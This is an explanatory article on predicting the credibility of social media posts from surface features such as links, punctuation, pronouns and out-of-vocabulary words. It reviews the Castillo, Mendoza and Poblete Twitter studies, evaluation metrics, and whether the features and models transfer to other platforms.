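# Surface Features of Social Media Posts as Credibility Signals, and Whether They Transfer Across Platforms

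## What it means to predict credibility from a post

Automatic credibility assessment is computing research on estimating how much people believe a piece of online content, or how much they should. Much of the work concerns short social media posts, because news often appears there before a journalist or official has confirmed it. A program can count features such as a post's links, its question marks and its author's followers, and learn from labelled examples which counts go with which label. The usual starting point is *Information Credibility on Twitter* by Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete (2011). Researchers have since applied the approach to other events, languages and platforms, but they have not always predicted the same thing.

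### Credibility and veracity

Credibility is how believable readers judge a post to be. Veracity is whether its claim is true, which someone has to establish by checking outside evidence. *Credibility and Computing Technology* (Tseng and Fogg, 1999) describes credibility as a perceived quality that does not reside in a person or a piece of information. Two people can therefore judge the same item differently, as *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online* (Metzger and Flanagin, 2015) points out, but the item's veracity does not vary with the reader.

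A false post can be highly credible. On 23 April 2013 hackers broke into the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) and posted "Breaking: Two explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured" (*Hackers cause stir with 'Obama injured' AP tweet*, 2013). There had been no explosions. According to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* (2013), the account had nearly two million followers, and after the post the Dow Jones share index fell 0.9%, then recovered almost as quickly. Twitter suspended the account after about 15 minutes and 4,000 reposts (ABC News, *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House*, 2013). The reposts don't prove that people believed the message, but the fall in share prices suggests that somebody acted on it.

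Users also disbelieve accurate posts. On 9 June 2025, California governor Gavin Newsom posted two photographs of troops sleeping on a floor during their deployment to Los Angeles. The San Francisco Chronicle had published the photographs that same day, but users of X (formerly Twitter) insisted that they dated from the 2021 evacuation of Afghanistan. *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops* (Tuquero, 2025) traced the error to wrong answers from the chatbots ChatGPT and Grok. One of the earliest doubters had asked why the pictures were so grainy. PolitiFact reported that in March 2026, users called a real video of a press briefing by the Israeli prime minister AI-generated because his hand appeared to have six fingers in one screenshot.

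Tseng and Fogg, writing about computer products, use "gullibility error" for believing something that does not merit belief and "incredulity error" for rejecting something sound. Readers make both errors, though they do much better than chance. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 participants rated the accuracy of true news and of news that fact-checkers had found false. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations. They were somewhat worse at accepting true items than at rejecting false ones (by 0.32 standard deviations), so on balance they leaned towards incredulity.

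A program that imitates readers should therefore pick up some information about truth, along with the readers' mistakes. It is hard to tell from these experiments how much information it would pick up, since the participants mostly rated news headlines selected by researchers, which differ from rumours posted in, for example, the first hour after an earthquake.

### Signals, surface features and context features

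A credibility signal is a single piece of information that a person or program uses as evidence when judging how credible something is. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya et al., 2024) takes this definition from the Credible Web Community Group, which has drafted a list of more than 200 signals. Some signals count in favour of the content and others against it, so anyone who combines them has to keep track of which way each one counts.

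Srba and colleagues divide credibility signals into content-based ones, which come from the content itself, and context-based ones, which come from its surroundings. Surface features are the content-based signals that a program can count in a post's text without understanding the claim, such as the number of links. A logical fallacy is also part of the content, but it is not a surface feature because finding one requires following the argument. Context features are properties of the author or of the post's spread, such as follower count or number of reposts.

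(Tseng and Fogg use the similar phrase "surface credibility" for belief that a person forms on simple inspection, for instance because a web page looks well designed. That is a judgement in the reader's mind, whereas a surface feature is a number computed from the post.)

The hacked AP tweet shows how much these sources of information can differ. Its surface features, as quoted above, are twelve words, no link and no question mark. Its context features are nearly two million followers and some 4,000 reposts. These were misleading signs of credibility, because the followers had signed up for the real AP. Neither set of features measures whether the explosions happened. Checking the claim required other sources. AP's own news wire carried no such story, and the White House press secretary said that the president was fine.

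Srba and colleagues call methods that compare content with reliable outside sources knowledge-based, and methods that analyze its language and style style-based. Style-based methods are useful in breaking news because the text is available as soon as it is posted, while the evidence may take hours to arrive. However, they can only use a correlation between how people write and whether others believe them, or whether they are right.

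### The unit under judgement

Studies also differ in what they label. Some label single posts. The 2011 Twitter study labeled topics, each made up of all the tweets that matched a set of keywords during a two-day window around a burst of activity. Topics contained as many as 10,000 tweets, but human judges gave each topic one label after seeing ten of its tweets. Other researchers label answers on question-and-answer forums, where each answer responds to a stated question and may run to several paragraphs.

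The same feature measures different things for a post, a topic and a forum answer. A single post either contains a question mark or does not. For a topic, the feature is the fraction of tweets that contain one, out of perhaps thousands. Forum answers can be long, so a raw count of their question marks partly measures length.

Tweets about the Chilean earthquake of February 2010 show how much averaging helps. In *Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media*, Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete (2013) hand-sorted tweets about seven confirmed truths and seven false rumours from the days after the quake. Of the tweets they could classify, 13.9% of those about false rumours questioned the story, compared with 2.6% of those about confirmed truths. A batch of 100 tweets would therefore contain about 14 questioning tweets for a typical false rumour and about 3 for a truth, which is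 a large enough difference to be useful. But most tweets do not question the story, and a single tweet of that kind is only 1.13 times as likely if the story is true as if it is false (97.4% divided by 86.1%), so it is almost useless as evidence on its own.

Averaging over the posts on a topic does not always reveal that a claim is false. Of 250 tweets about a false report of looting in parts of Santiago, 218 affirmed it and 2 denied it. But classifying topics is generally easier than classifying individual posts, so 80% accuracy on topics is not equivalent to 80% accuracy on posts.

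### How a classifier scores a post

A classifier is a rule, learned from labelled examples, that assigns new cases to categories. Logistic regression is among the simplest. It takes the features of a post as a list of numbers, the vector x, and returns

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each feature, and w·x is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. The constant b sets the score of a post whose features are all zero. The formula converts any total to a number between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability. During training, the computer searches for the w and b that make the labels of the example posts as probable as possible.

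Take an invented post that reads "Mill Road bridge has colapsed?? Council statement:" followed by a link. Suppose the classifier uses three features and training has produced these weights, also invented, with b = 0.4.

| Feature | Value in the post | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Question marks | 2 | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Out-of-vocabulary words ("colapsed") | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

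An out-of-vocabulary word is one missing from a chosen reference list. The contributions add up to −0.9, and adding the constant of 0.4 gives −0.5, so p = 1 / (1 + exp(0.5)) = 0.38. This is below the cut-off of 0.5, so the classifier puts the post in the negative class.

If the author deletes the two question marks, the total rises to 1.1 and p to 0.75. The post now lands in the positive class, although the bridge is in whatever state it was in before. (One might object that the author now sounds more certain. That is true, and it may well affect readers, but it does not affect the bridge.)

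The training labels determine what the probability p estimates. Suppose a model gives p = 0.38 for a post saying that a bridge has collapsed. If the labels record what readers thought of posts, 0.38 estimates the chance that readers would believe this one. If the labels record the results of fact-checks, it estimates the chance that the bridge has collapsed. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so it is easy to report one probability and discuss it as if it were the other.

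### Measuring how well it works

Accuracy is the share of cases that the classifier labels correctly. It means little without the majority baseline, the accuracy obtained by always predicting the more common label. If 90 of 100 posts are true, a rule that calls every post true is 90% accurate but detects no false posts. Real data can be this lopsided. When Castillo and colleagues grouped tweets from the Chilean earthquake into clusters and labelled the newsworthy ones, 27 of the 30 were confirmed truths.

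Suppose a classifier flags 12 of the 100 posts as false, and 6 of those 12 are false. It finds 6 of the 10 false posts and wrongly flags 6 of the 90 true ones, so it labels 84 + 6 = 90 posts correctly. Its accuracy is 90%, the same as that of the constant rule, but it is more useful because the constant rule finds no false posts. Other measures distinguish the two.

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are false, here 6 of 12, or 50%. Recall is the share of false posts that the classifier flags, here 6 of 10, or 60%. A stricter cut-off usually raises precision and lowers recall. Both measures also depend on which class they are calculated for. For the *true* posts, the constant rule has a recall of 100% and a precision of 90%, even though it flags no false posts.

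Kappa measures agreement between predictions and labels beyond what chance would produce. If a is the accuracy and c is the agreement expected by chance, then kappa = (a − c) / (1 − c). The classifier labels 88% of posts as true, and 90% are true. If its predictions were unrelated to the labels, both would be "true" for 0.88 × 0.90 = 79.2% of posts and both would be "false" for 0.12 × 0.10 = 1.2%, so c = 0.804. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.49. For the constant rule, c equals the accuracy, so kappa is 0.

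AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the scores rank cases, without using a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. With 90 true and 10 false posts, there are 900 pairs to compare. If the true post scores higher in 720 of them and lower in the rest, the AUC is 0.8. The constant rule gives every post the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5, which is chance level.

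The mix of true and false posts in the test data matters a good deal. Suppose we test the same classifier, with the same success and error rates, on 50 true and 50 false posts.

| Measure | Constant rule, 90 true and 10 false | Classifier, 90 true and 10 false | Classifier, 50 true and 50 false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 77% |
| Majority baseline | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Precision on false posts | undefined | 50% | 90% |
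| Recall on false posts | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Accuracy falls and precision nearly doubles, although the classifier has not changed. In 2011, Castillo and colleagues used an almost even split of 306 topics that judges thought almost certainly true and 302 that they doubted, so their precision figures would not hold for a stream in which nine items in ten are credible.

All these measures must be calculated on cases that the classifier did not see during training, since it could otherwise score well by memorising. Cross-validation is the standard way to do this with a small dataset. The 2011 study used three-fold cross-validation, in which researchers divide the data into three parts, train on two, test on the third, and rotate until each part has been the test set once. In some experiments, the 2013 study instead held out a single topic at a time and trained on all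 the others. Both methods draw the test cases from the same collection as the training cases, so good results are evidence that the classifier would work on more data of that kind, but little evidence that it would work on later events or another website.

### Two kinds of transfer

People who report that credibility features "transfer" to a new platform may mean feature-set transfer or model transfer. Feature-set transfer means computing the same features on the new platform and training a new classifier there. Model transfer means applying a classifier trained on one platform, language or event to another without retraining. In the bridge example, feature-set transfer would still involve counting links, question marks and unlisted words, but would require new labels and produce new values for w and b. Model transfer would keep the values 1.2, −0.8, −0.5 and 0.4.

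Model transfer is a much harder test than feature-set transfer. On a forum where question marks go with credible answers rather than doubtful ones, a retrained classifier would learn a positive weight for them and might do very well. The old classifier would still subtract 0.8 for every question mark, so it would make more errors as people used more of them. Feature-set transfer can therefore succeed even when a cue's meaning reverses.

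Castillo and colleagues raised the possibility of feature-set transfer in 2011, when they remarked that most of their features were generic enough to apply in other environments. In 2013 they attempted model transfer by applying classifiers trained on English-language topics to Spanish tweets about the Chilean earthquake.

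## The surface features and how they are counted

Most surface features in credibility research are older than the 2011 Twitter study. Researchers had already used them to find well-written forum answers and useful blog posts, so the original reasons for counting them often have more to do with the quality of the writing than with whether it is true.

### Where the lists came from

Yahoo! Answers was a website where users answered one another's questions, and the answers ranged from excellent to abusive. *Finding High-Quality Content in Social Media* (Agichtein, Castillo and colleagues, 2008) looked for the good ones by measuring how far a text departed from ordinary writing. It calculated punctuation, capitals and spacing as percentages of all characters, counted spelling mistakes and out-of-vocabulary (OOV) words, and applied readability formulas, which use word and sentence length to estimate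 how hard a text is to read.

*Credibility Improves Topical Blog Post Retrieval* (Weerkamp and de Rijke, 2008) used similar features to improve search results for blogs. It started from a 2006 framework by Rubin and Liddy, which lists what might make a blog credible, such as the blogger's credentials, honesty and biases, the accuracy of the information, and the "literary appeal" of the writing. Weerkamp and de Rijke kept only the indicators that a program could estimate reliably from their collection of posts, which ruled out honesty and biases. They used capitalization, emoticons, words in all capitals and spelling to measure literary appeal, and post length to measure completeness.

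Weerkamp and de Rijke illustrate the idea with two posts matching the query "tennis". In one, a school student describes a day of tennis and a picnic, with misspellings, no capitals at the start of sentences and many personal pronouns. The other reports that Venus Williams has withdrawn from a tournament with a knee injury. They consider the second post obviously more credible, and it is more useful to someone looking for tennis news. But the features in this pair distinguish a news report from a diary entry, and there is little reason to doubt that the student played tennis.

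Carlos Castillo, a co-author of the Yahoo! Answers study, then helped bring features of this kind to Twitter. The 2011 list has 23 features for a single tweet and others for authors, topics and the spread of reposts. Castillo and colleagues cite the Yahoo! Answers work as one of their models. He also worked on the browser extension described in *TweetCred* (Gupta, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2014), which scores tweets as they appear on the screen. It uses 45 features that a program can obtain from a single tweet and its metadata.

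*Fact Checking in Community Forums* (Mihaylova, Nakov and colleagues, 2018) applied the list to Qatar Living, a forum about life in Qatar. It uses 31 features and attributes most of them to the 2011 study, although the 2011 list has no images, email addresses, phone numbers or sentence counts. The additions are the number of interrogative sentences, counts of five parts of speech, and the number of words missing from the vocabulary of Google's word2vec language model. The paper names only 28 features, so reproducing all 31 would require the published code. It describes the person posting with a separate group of features from *Do Not Trust the Trolls* (Nakov, 2017).

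Over these ten years the target changed from quality to credibility and then to veracity, while the features stayed much the same. The table compares the message features of the 2011 study with those in the Qatar Living set. Tokens are the units, such as words, numbers and punctuation marks, that a program splits a text into.

| Family | Castillo and colleagues, single tweets | Mihaylova and colleagues, forum answers |
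|---|---|---|
| Links | Number of links; whether the domain is among the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 most popular | Number of links, images, email addresses and phone numbers |
| Question and exclamation marks | Present or absent; several present or not | Number of single, double and triple marks |
| Pronouns | Present or absent, by person | Number by person, also as a share of all pronouns |
| Sentence form | None | Number and average length of sentences; interrogative sentences; parts of speech |
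| OOV words | None | Words missing from the Google News vocabulary |
| Length | Characters and words | Tokens |
| Capitals | Share of capital letters | None |
| Emoticons | Smiling or frowning, present or absent | Number of positive and negative ones |
| Twitter conventions | Hashtag, user mention, stock symbol, "RT" mark | None |

The 2011 list also includes the day of the week and counts of positive and negative words. Mihaylova and colleagues put sentiment words in a different group, with hedges such as "possibly".

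### Features tied to Twitter

Castillo and colleagues divide their message features into Twitter-independent and Twitter-dependent ones. Length, question marks and exclamation marks are Twitter-independent because they apply to any written post. Hashtags and "RT", which users typed before a message they were reposting, are Twitter-dependent. Mentions of other users with the @ sign and stock symbols with a dollar sign also depend on a site's conventions.

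On a forum without these conventions, a program that looks for them returns zero for every post, and a feature that never varies can't help a classifier. The rules can also give wrong counts on Twitter. The 2011 study identified a repost by the characters "RT" followed by a space, which a literal search would also find in "ALERT tsunami warning".

Some of the independent features transfer less well across platforms than they appear to. Message length can be measured on every platform, but a 130-character tweet in 2011 was close to the 140-character limit, while a forum answer of the same length is short.

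### Links

A program counts links by searching the text for patterns such as "http://" or "www." For a whole topic, Castillo and colleagues calculated the fraction of tweets with at least one link. They expected links to be informative because a link cites an outside source that readers can check. The Qatar Living set also includes counts of email addresses and phone numbers, which on a forum may be the answer itself. For example, one question in that dataset asks for a telephone company's customer service number.

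The popularity of the linked domain is a crude substitute for the quality of the source. The program extracts the domain from the address and looks it up in a ranking. This favours large news sites, but also large sites where anybody can upload anything, over a town council's website, which might be the best source on whether a bridge has closed. Gupta and colleagues instead looked up each link's score in Web of Trust, a service that rates websites using reports from users and third parties. These scores are closer to a measure of source quality, but they rely on judgements from outside the post.

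Link-shortening services replace a long address with a few characters on their own domain, so the text no longer contains the name of the site it cites. A program that looks up the domain without following the link will record the popularity of the shortening service instead of that of the cited site. Following the link identifies the cited site if the link still works, but requires an extra web request for each address.

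Expanding short links also changes the counts for a topic. If 60 tweets contain 60 different short links to the same newspaper article, the topic has 60 distinct short links but only one distinct page, which accounts for 100% of the expanded links. The 2011 study recorded all three quantities, which together can show whether people are citing many sources or one.

Weerkamp and de Rijke left out links. Earlier experiments had found no benefit from using the link structure between pages to rank blog posts, and performance fell in one of them. This is weak evidence about links inside social media posts, because link structure mostly concerns links to a page, whereas the later studies count the links a post contains.

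### Question marks and exclamation marks

The 2011 study recorded whether a tweet contained a question mark, whether it contained an exclamation mark, and whether it contained several of either. These features only require counting characters.

Researchers had two reasons to expect punctuation to signal credibility. Castillo and colleagues thought that question marks would show how certain users were about the information they passed on, in line with their finding that, after the Chilean earthquake, people questioned false rumours more often than true ones. Counting question marks misses tweets that question a rumour without using one, such as "nobody has confirmed this". Agichtein and colleagues treated repeated question marks and strings of dots as symptoms of careless writing. A single question mark fits the first explanation better and "?????" fits the second, which is a reason to count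 them separately, as the Qatar Living set does.

Counting single, double, and triple question marks separately requires a convention for overlaps. The string "???" contains three question marks, one triple mark, and either one or two double marks, depending on whether the program allows overlaps. Mihaylova and colleagues do not specify whether they allowed them, so two programmers could follow their description and get different counts from the same post.

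Web addresses also cause errors, because many contain a question mark before a search term or page number. Unless the program removes links first, it counts a post with such a link as containing a question.

### Pronouns

To find pronouns, the program compares each word with three short lists: first person (I, me, my, we, us), second person (you, your) and third person (he, she, they and so on). The 2011 study recorded only whether a tweet contained a pronoun from each list. For the Qatar Living work, *Automatic Fact-Checking Using Context and Discourse Information* (Atanasova, Nakov and colleagues, 2019) describes two measures, the number of pronouns in each person and that number divided by all pronouns in the answer. An answer with three first-person pronouns and one third-person pronoun has a first-person count of 3 and a first-person share of 0.75. The count tends to rise with the length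 of the answer, but the share need not.

It is less clear why pronouns would be related to credibility. Castillo and colleagues give no specific reason, though they mention that some users contribute first-person observations in emergencies, and "we felt it here" may be valuable evidence of an earthquake. Weerkamp and de Rijke treated a large number of personal pronouns as a sign of a diary and counted it against a post. Both ideas are plausible, but they imply opposite relationships between pronouns and credibility.

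Mihaylova and colleagues also looked for phrases such as "I believe" and "I certainly know", which combine a first-person pronoun with a verb that expresses some degree of certainty. They grouped these separately from the 31. The phrases seem more promising to me than the pronoun count, which scores "I checked with the ministry" and "I love this forum" the same.

Informal spelling causes some of the errors. The person who asked the visa question discussed below wrote "Can U please answer me", and a search using a standard pronoun list will find "me" but miss "U". Converting everything to lower case, a common first step, counts a false pronoun when it turns the country "US" into "us". When an answer has no pronouns, the share is zero divided by zero, and the programmer has to choose a value.

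### Sentence form

The Qatar Living set includes the number of sentences and, apparently, their average length in tokens. Agichtein and colleagues had used related measures as rough indicators of text complexity, which they assumed was related to quality.

Splitting text into sentences is easy for newspaper articles but harder for forum posts. A simple program that ends a sentence at every full stop splits "Approx. 6 months" into two sentences and may produce several empty ones from a string of dots. Some users leave out full stops altogether, so the program treats a whole paragraph as one very long sentence.

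Interrogative sentences are even harder to count. Cong, Wang and colleagues (2008) reported in *Finding Question-Answer Pairs from Online Forums* that 30% of questions did not end with a question mark, and they detected questions from typical word sequences instead. A rule based on question marks would misclassify the first two sentences of the visa question by grammatical form. The first begins as a statement, "I have heard its not possible", but ends with a question mark. The second, "Can U please answer me", is a question but ends with two dots. Such a rule would also make the new feature nearly a copy of the punctuation count. Mihaylova and colleagues do not give their rule.

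A program called a tagger labels each word's part of speech, such as noun, verb or adjective, using the word itself and its neighbours. Agichtein and colleagues used sequences of up to five of these labels to measure how grammatical a text was. They found, for example, that "how to" followed by a verb was typical of lower-quality questions, while "how do I remove" was more typical of well-formed ones. The Qatar Living set has only the totals for nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and pronouns. These totals don't record word order, so a grammatical sentence and a shuffled version of it would get the same values if the tagger labelled every word correctly in both.

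Taggers also categorize some words differently. In "this has been answered", some label "this" a pronoun and others a determiner, the class that includes "the". The totals are raw counts, whereas Mihaylova and colleagues divided their counts of hedges and similar markers by the number of words.

### Out-of-vocabulary words

A program looks up each word of the post in a reference vocabulary and counts the missing words as out-of-vocabulary (OOV). The OOV share is this count divided by the total number of words in the post. The choice of vocabulary affects the result more than anything else in the calculation.

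Agichtein and colleagues built V from Yahoo! Answers. They listed the k most frequent words on the site, for several values of k between 50 and 5,000, and calculated a feature for each list, such as the fraction of an answer's words outside the top 1,000. Under this definition, slang common on the site is in the vocabulary, but a correctly spelled technical term may not be. Weerkamp and de Rijke instead measured spelling, as 1 minus the fraction of words that are misspelled or unknown, so a 50-word post with two such words scores 1 − 2/50 = 0.96. They assumed that a credible author should be able to write without many spelling errors.

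Mihaylova and colleagues used a vocabulary from outside the forum, the 3 million words and phrases in Google's published word2vec results. Word2vec is a program that learns a list of numbers for each word from the words that appear near it, and Google ran it on about 100 billion words of news. Mihaylova and colleagues expected words missing from this vocabulary to indicate slang or a foreign language, among other things.

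The list is a poor spelling checker, however. The training command, reproduced in Cultural Cartography's *CBOW embeddings trained Google News dataset*, set a minimum count of ten, so a misspelling that occurred ten times in 100 billion words could get in. In *Google's trained Word2Vec model in Python*, McCormick (2016) found both "misspelled" and "mispelled" in the vocabulary.

He also found that it lacks "a", "and" and "of", as well as plain numbers such as "100". In the phrase "a copy of a passport and a form", all eight words are correctly spelled, but five are out of vocabulary. Unless the program discards such common words before the lookup, the OOV count of a long answer will mostly reflect how often the author used them.

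Tokenizing adds its own errors. A program that splits text only at spaces will treat "Months...." as one word, dots included, and is unlikely to find it in any vocabulary. It then counts an ordinary word as slang or a foreign word because of the punctuation. Even with perfect tokenizing, the same word can be unusual in one community and normal in another.

### Length, capitals and emoticons

Weerkamp and de Rijke assumed that a credible post is long enough to give the reader convincing information. They scored length as the logarithm of the number of words, so going from 50 words to 100 adds as much to the score as going from 500 to 1,000.

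They counted the share of sentences starting with a capital in a post's favour, as a sign of good style, ignoring sentences of fewer than five words. They counted words entirely in capitals against it, as shouting. Castillo and colleagues used the share of capital letters in a tweet and, for topics, the fraction of tweets in which more than 30% of the characters were capitals. Acronyms are a problem because the letters alone don't show whether a word is a name, like "NATO", or a shout, like "HELP".

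Emoticons are sequences such as :-) that a program finds by comparing the text with a list. Weerkamp and de Rijke treated heavy use of them as a sign that a post was less credible, while the 2011 study separated smiling from frowning ones as part of examining users' emotions. A program that searches for the displeased face :/ without checking the surrounding text will wrongly count every address that begins with "http://".

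These features leave out much of what people mean by style. *Probabilistic Graphical Models for Credibility Analysis in Evolving Online Communities* (Mukherjee, 2017) quotes a health-forum user who reports that Xanax caused hallucinations, "a demonic feel" and peeling skin. Mukherjee doubts the claim because of how the user wrote it. Yet the post is three short, correctly spelled sentences with no question marks, exclamation marks or emoticons. The only feature above that stands out is the use of first-person pronouns, which make up four of the post's 21 words. The doubt seems to come from the choice of words, above all "demonic", which these counts do not measure.

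### Three answers about a visa

Mihaylova and colleagues give an example from the Qatar Living (QL) forum in which a user asks whether a visit visa can be extended beyond six months. One person replies "Maximum period is 9 Months....", which is false according to an official government website. Another replies "6 months maximum", which is true. A third, also correct, complains that "This has been anwered in QL so many times", asks the user to search the forum, and adds "BTW answer is 6 months." Annotators had rated all three as good answers because they address the question.

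The table gives hand counts for the three answers. The last three rows come from the older lists and are not among the named Qatar Living features.

| Feature | "Maximum period is 9 Months...." (false) | "6 months maximum" (true) | "This has been anwered…" (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links, emails, phone numbers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Question and exclamation marks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Personal pronouns | 0 | 0 | 0 |
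| Emoticons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interrogative sentences | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentences | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Words, counting numerals | 5 | 3 | 21 |
| Words per sentence | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Verbs | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Misspelled words | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Words in capitals | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Punctuation, share of characters | 13% | 0% | 3% |

The first five rows are zero for all three answers, so they cannot help tell true from false. The two short answers differ by two words and a verb, which is of little use. The false answer has five words, while the true ones have three and 21. A logistic regression that used only length would therefore score the false answer between the two true ones, whatever weight it learned. The same applies to words per sentence and to verbs.

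The false answer scores higher on spelling than the longest answer, which is correct but contains "anwered". Under Weerkamp and de Rijke's formula, the longest answer scores 1 − 1/21 = 0.95 if only misspellings count, while the false answer scores 1. "QL" and "BTW" would also count as shouting. In the Qatar Living set, "anwered" is an out-of-vocabulary (OOV) word only if it is missing from the Google News vocabulary, which includes the misspelling "mispelled".

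Only the punctuation share separates the false answer from both true ones, because the false answer has four dots. Nothing suggests that this is more than a coincidence, since the person who asked the question also ended sentences with strings of dots. If a program left the dots attached to "Months", it might also count that as an OOV word, and a classifier could then get this case right because of a tokenizing error.

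The important words are "6" and "9", and the features count both only as numerals. Mihaylova and colleagues point out that a reader could guess the right answer because "6 months" appears many times in the same thread and in others. A program can use that clue too, but only by comparing the answer with other posts.

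## Studies that use readers' judgements as the label

The quickest way to label many posts is to ask people whether they believe them, and much of the early research on Twitter did this. Checking the claims takes longer and may be impossible during a breaking story. A classifier trained on readers' judgements learns to predict whether readers will believe a post. This suited Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete (2011), who described their aim as approximating users' perceptions of credibility.

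### The 2011 Twitter study

Castillo and colleagues collected bursts of Twitter activity over two months in 2010, and a first classifier picked out 747 topics as news. They then paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to judge each topic, with seven workers per topic. The workers read ten of the topic's tweets and a one-sentence description, chose a credibility level and wrote a sentence to justify it. A topic received a label only if at least five workers agreed.

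In a preliminary round, the workers called almost every topic "likely to be true". Castillo and colleagues thought this answer too general to be useful and removed the option. Using the remaining options, workers rated 306 topics "almost certainly true", 237 "likely to be false" and 65 "almost certainly false". The researchers left out the other 139 topics, which were ambiguous, and merged the two "false" groups into one class of 302.

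Removing the "likely to be true" option changed what the labels mean. A worker who thought a story was probably true now had to overstate their confidence, call it likely false or say they were undecided. Since workers had rated almost everything "likely to be true" the first time, they probably had only mild doubts about many of the 237 topics labelled "likely to be false". The even split between the classes comes partly from the answer options and is poor evidence of how often readers disbelieve news on Twitter.

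The instructions to workers, which Castillo and colleagues reproduced in 2013, gave "Spain wins the 2010 FIFA world cup in extra time" as an example of news and "Microsoft releases Office 2012" as an example of a rumour. The two are equally well written, so a reader can only tell them apart by knowing something about football and software. The labels therefore probably reflect some knowledge of the facts as well as impressions of the tweets.

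The best classifier was a decision tree, which labels a topic by testing its features one at a time. It reached 86% accuracy with a kappa of 0.72, against 50.3% accuracy for always guessing the larger class. The tree first split topics by the share of their tweets that contained a link, and topics with few links tended to end up in the doubted class. Tests for negative words and exclamation marks came soon after. In a separate comparison of the two classes, doubted topics also had more tweets with question marks and smiling emoticons.

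Reading a cue's general direction from a tree is risky because every question below the root applies only to the topics that reach it. For example, positive words were more common in doubted topics when the two classes were compared, but among the topics that reached the tree's question about positive tweets, a *low* share led to the doubted class. The result for links is safer because it comes from the root question, which applies to every topic.

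Castillo and colleagues also trained decision trees on each group of features separately. Accuracy was 74% with twenty text features, including links, hashtags and sentiment words, 73% with seven author features, 76% with six features of how the topic spread, and 79% with four features measuring how far a single link, hashtag, user mention or author dominated the topic. They concluded that text and author features were not enough by themselves.

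The ranking of these groups is less informative than it looks. Every success rate reported for them is a multiple of 1/33, which suggests a test on 33 topics from each class. If so, the text features classified 49 of 66 topics correctly and the best group classified 52, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### The 2013 reanalysis

Two years later, in the paper that also contains the Spanish earthquake test, the same three researchers went back to their English topics. They now had 288 topics, 152 credible and 136 not, for a majority baseline of 52.8%. They used leave-one-out testing, which holds out one topic at a time.

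The results were much weaker. With the full set of features, the best method reached 61.8% accuracy. After the researchers selected the 16 most useful features, logistic regression reached 62.4%, with a kappa of 0.24 and an AUC of 0.64. They seem to have selected the features using all the topics, including those later used for testing, which would slightly inflate even this figure. With 288 topics, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so the classifier beats the baseline, but not by much.

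| | 2011 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Topics in the two classes | 306 and 302 | 152 and 136 |
| Best method | Decision tree | Logistic regression |
| Testing | Three-fold cross-validation | Leave-one-out |
| Majority baseline | 50.3% | 52.8% |
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 62.4% |
| Kappa | 0.72 | 0.24 |

The cues mostly point in the same direction as in the earlier study. Readers tended to believe topics with longer tweets, more links, and more links to the 10,000 most visited domains. They tended to doubt topics with more question marks, exclamation marks, and first- and third-person pronouns. The pronoun result fits the idea that personal pronouns mark a diary entry better than the idea that they mark a valuable eyewitness account. But Castillo and colleagues read these directions from plots of the two classes, and a model using all 16 features is right only 62% of the time, so no single cue can be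 very informative.

### Why the two results differ

A fall from 86% to 62% is too large to be chance. A shortage of training data is also an unlikely cause, because leave-one-out testing trains on 287 topics, which is not drastically fewer than the 405 or so in two-thirds of 608. The learning method doesn't explain the fall either, because when the researchers tried the same kind of decision tree again in 2013, it was not among the three best methods, the weakest of which scored 59.4%.

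One possible cause is the make-up of the doubted class. In 2011 it contained only topics that workers had called false. In 2013, Castillo and colleagues wrote that they had joined "the remaining credibility labels" into it. Taken literally, that includes topics on which the workers could not decide, which would be harder to classify. However, the researchers report the same labelling counts as in 2011 and don't explain how they arrived at 288 topics, so it is unclear which topics they used.

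Another possible cause is how they tested the classifiers. In 2011, for the classifier that separated news from chat, they first drew a random sample with replacement, three times the size of the dataset. Such a sample can include the same topic several times. If it is then split into training and test parts, copies of one topic can end up in both, and the classifier can score well by recognising topics from the training part.

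The effect would be large. In a sample three times the size of the dataset, a topic in the test part has on average three other copies, and three-fold cross-validation would put an average of two of them in the training part. The chance that none is there is about e⁻², or 14%, so roughly 86% of the test cases would have an exact duplicate among the training cases. The printed accuracy of 89.121% suggests that this did happen, because it corresponds to 1,024 correct answers out of 1,149, and 1,149 is three times the 383 topics in that dataset. In 2013 the news classifier scored only 80%, although it had two categories instead of three.

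For the *credibility* classifier, Castillo and colleagues mention three-fold cross-validation in their 2011 study but no resampling, so duplicates may not have affected the 86% accuracy. The printed figures do not settle whether they did. An accuracy of 86.0119% is impossible with 608 topics, since 523 correct answers would give 86.0197%. It matches 289 correct answers out of 336, and the error rates and kappa all fit a test on 160 believed and 176 doubted topics. Castillo and colleagues do not explain where a set of 336 topics came from.

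Until somebody explains this, the 2013 figure is the better estimate of how well these features predict readers' judgements of English-language topics. The 2013 study clearly describes its leave-one-out testing on distinct topics, which avoids the problem of duplicates. The 86% figure is probably better known, so it is worth checking which one a later paper uses for comparison.

### Predicting before the burst

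A warning system would have to work before a topic becomes popular. In 2013, Castillo and colleagues simulated this by recalculating the features using only the tweets posted before the first burst of activity. They applied the news classifier, then the credibility classifier to the topics it labelled as news. Accuracy was 74.9%, with a kappa of 0.47 and an AUC of 0.86. When they accepted only predictions that scored at least 0.6, accuracy rose to 79.9%.

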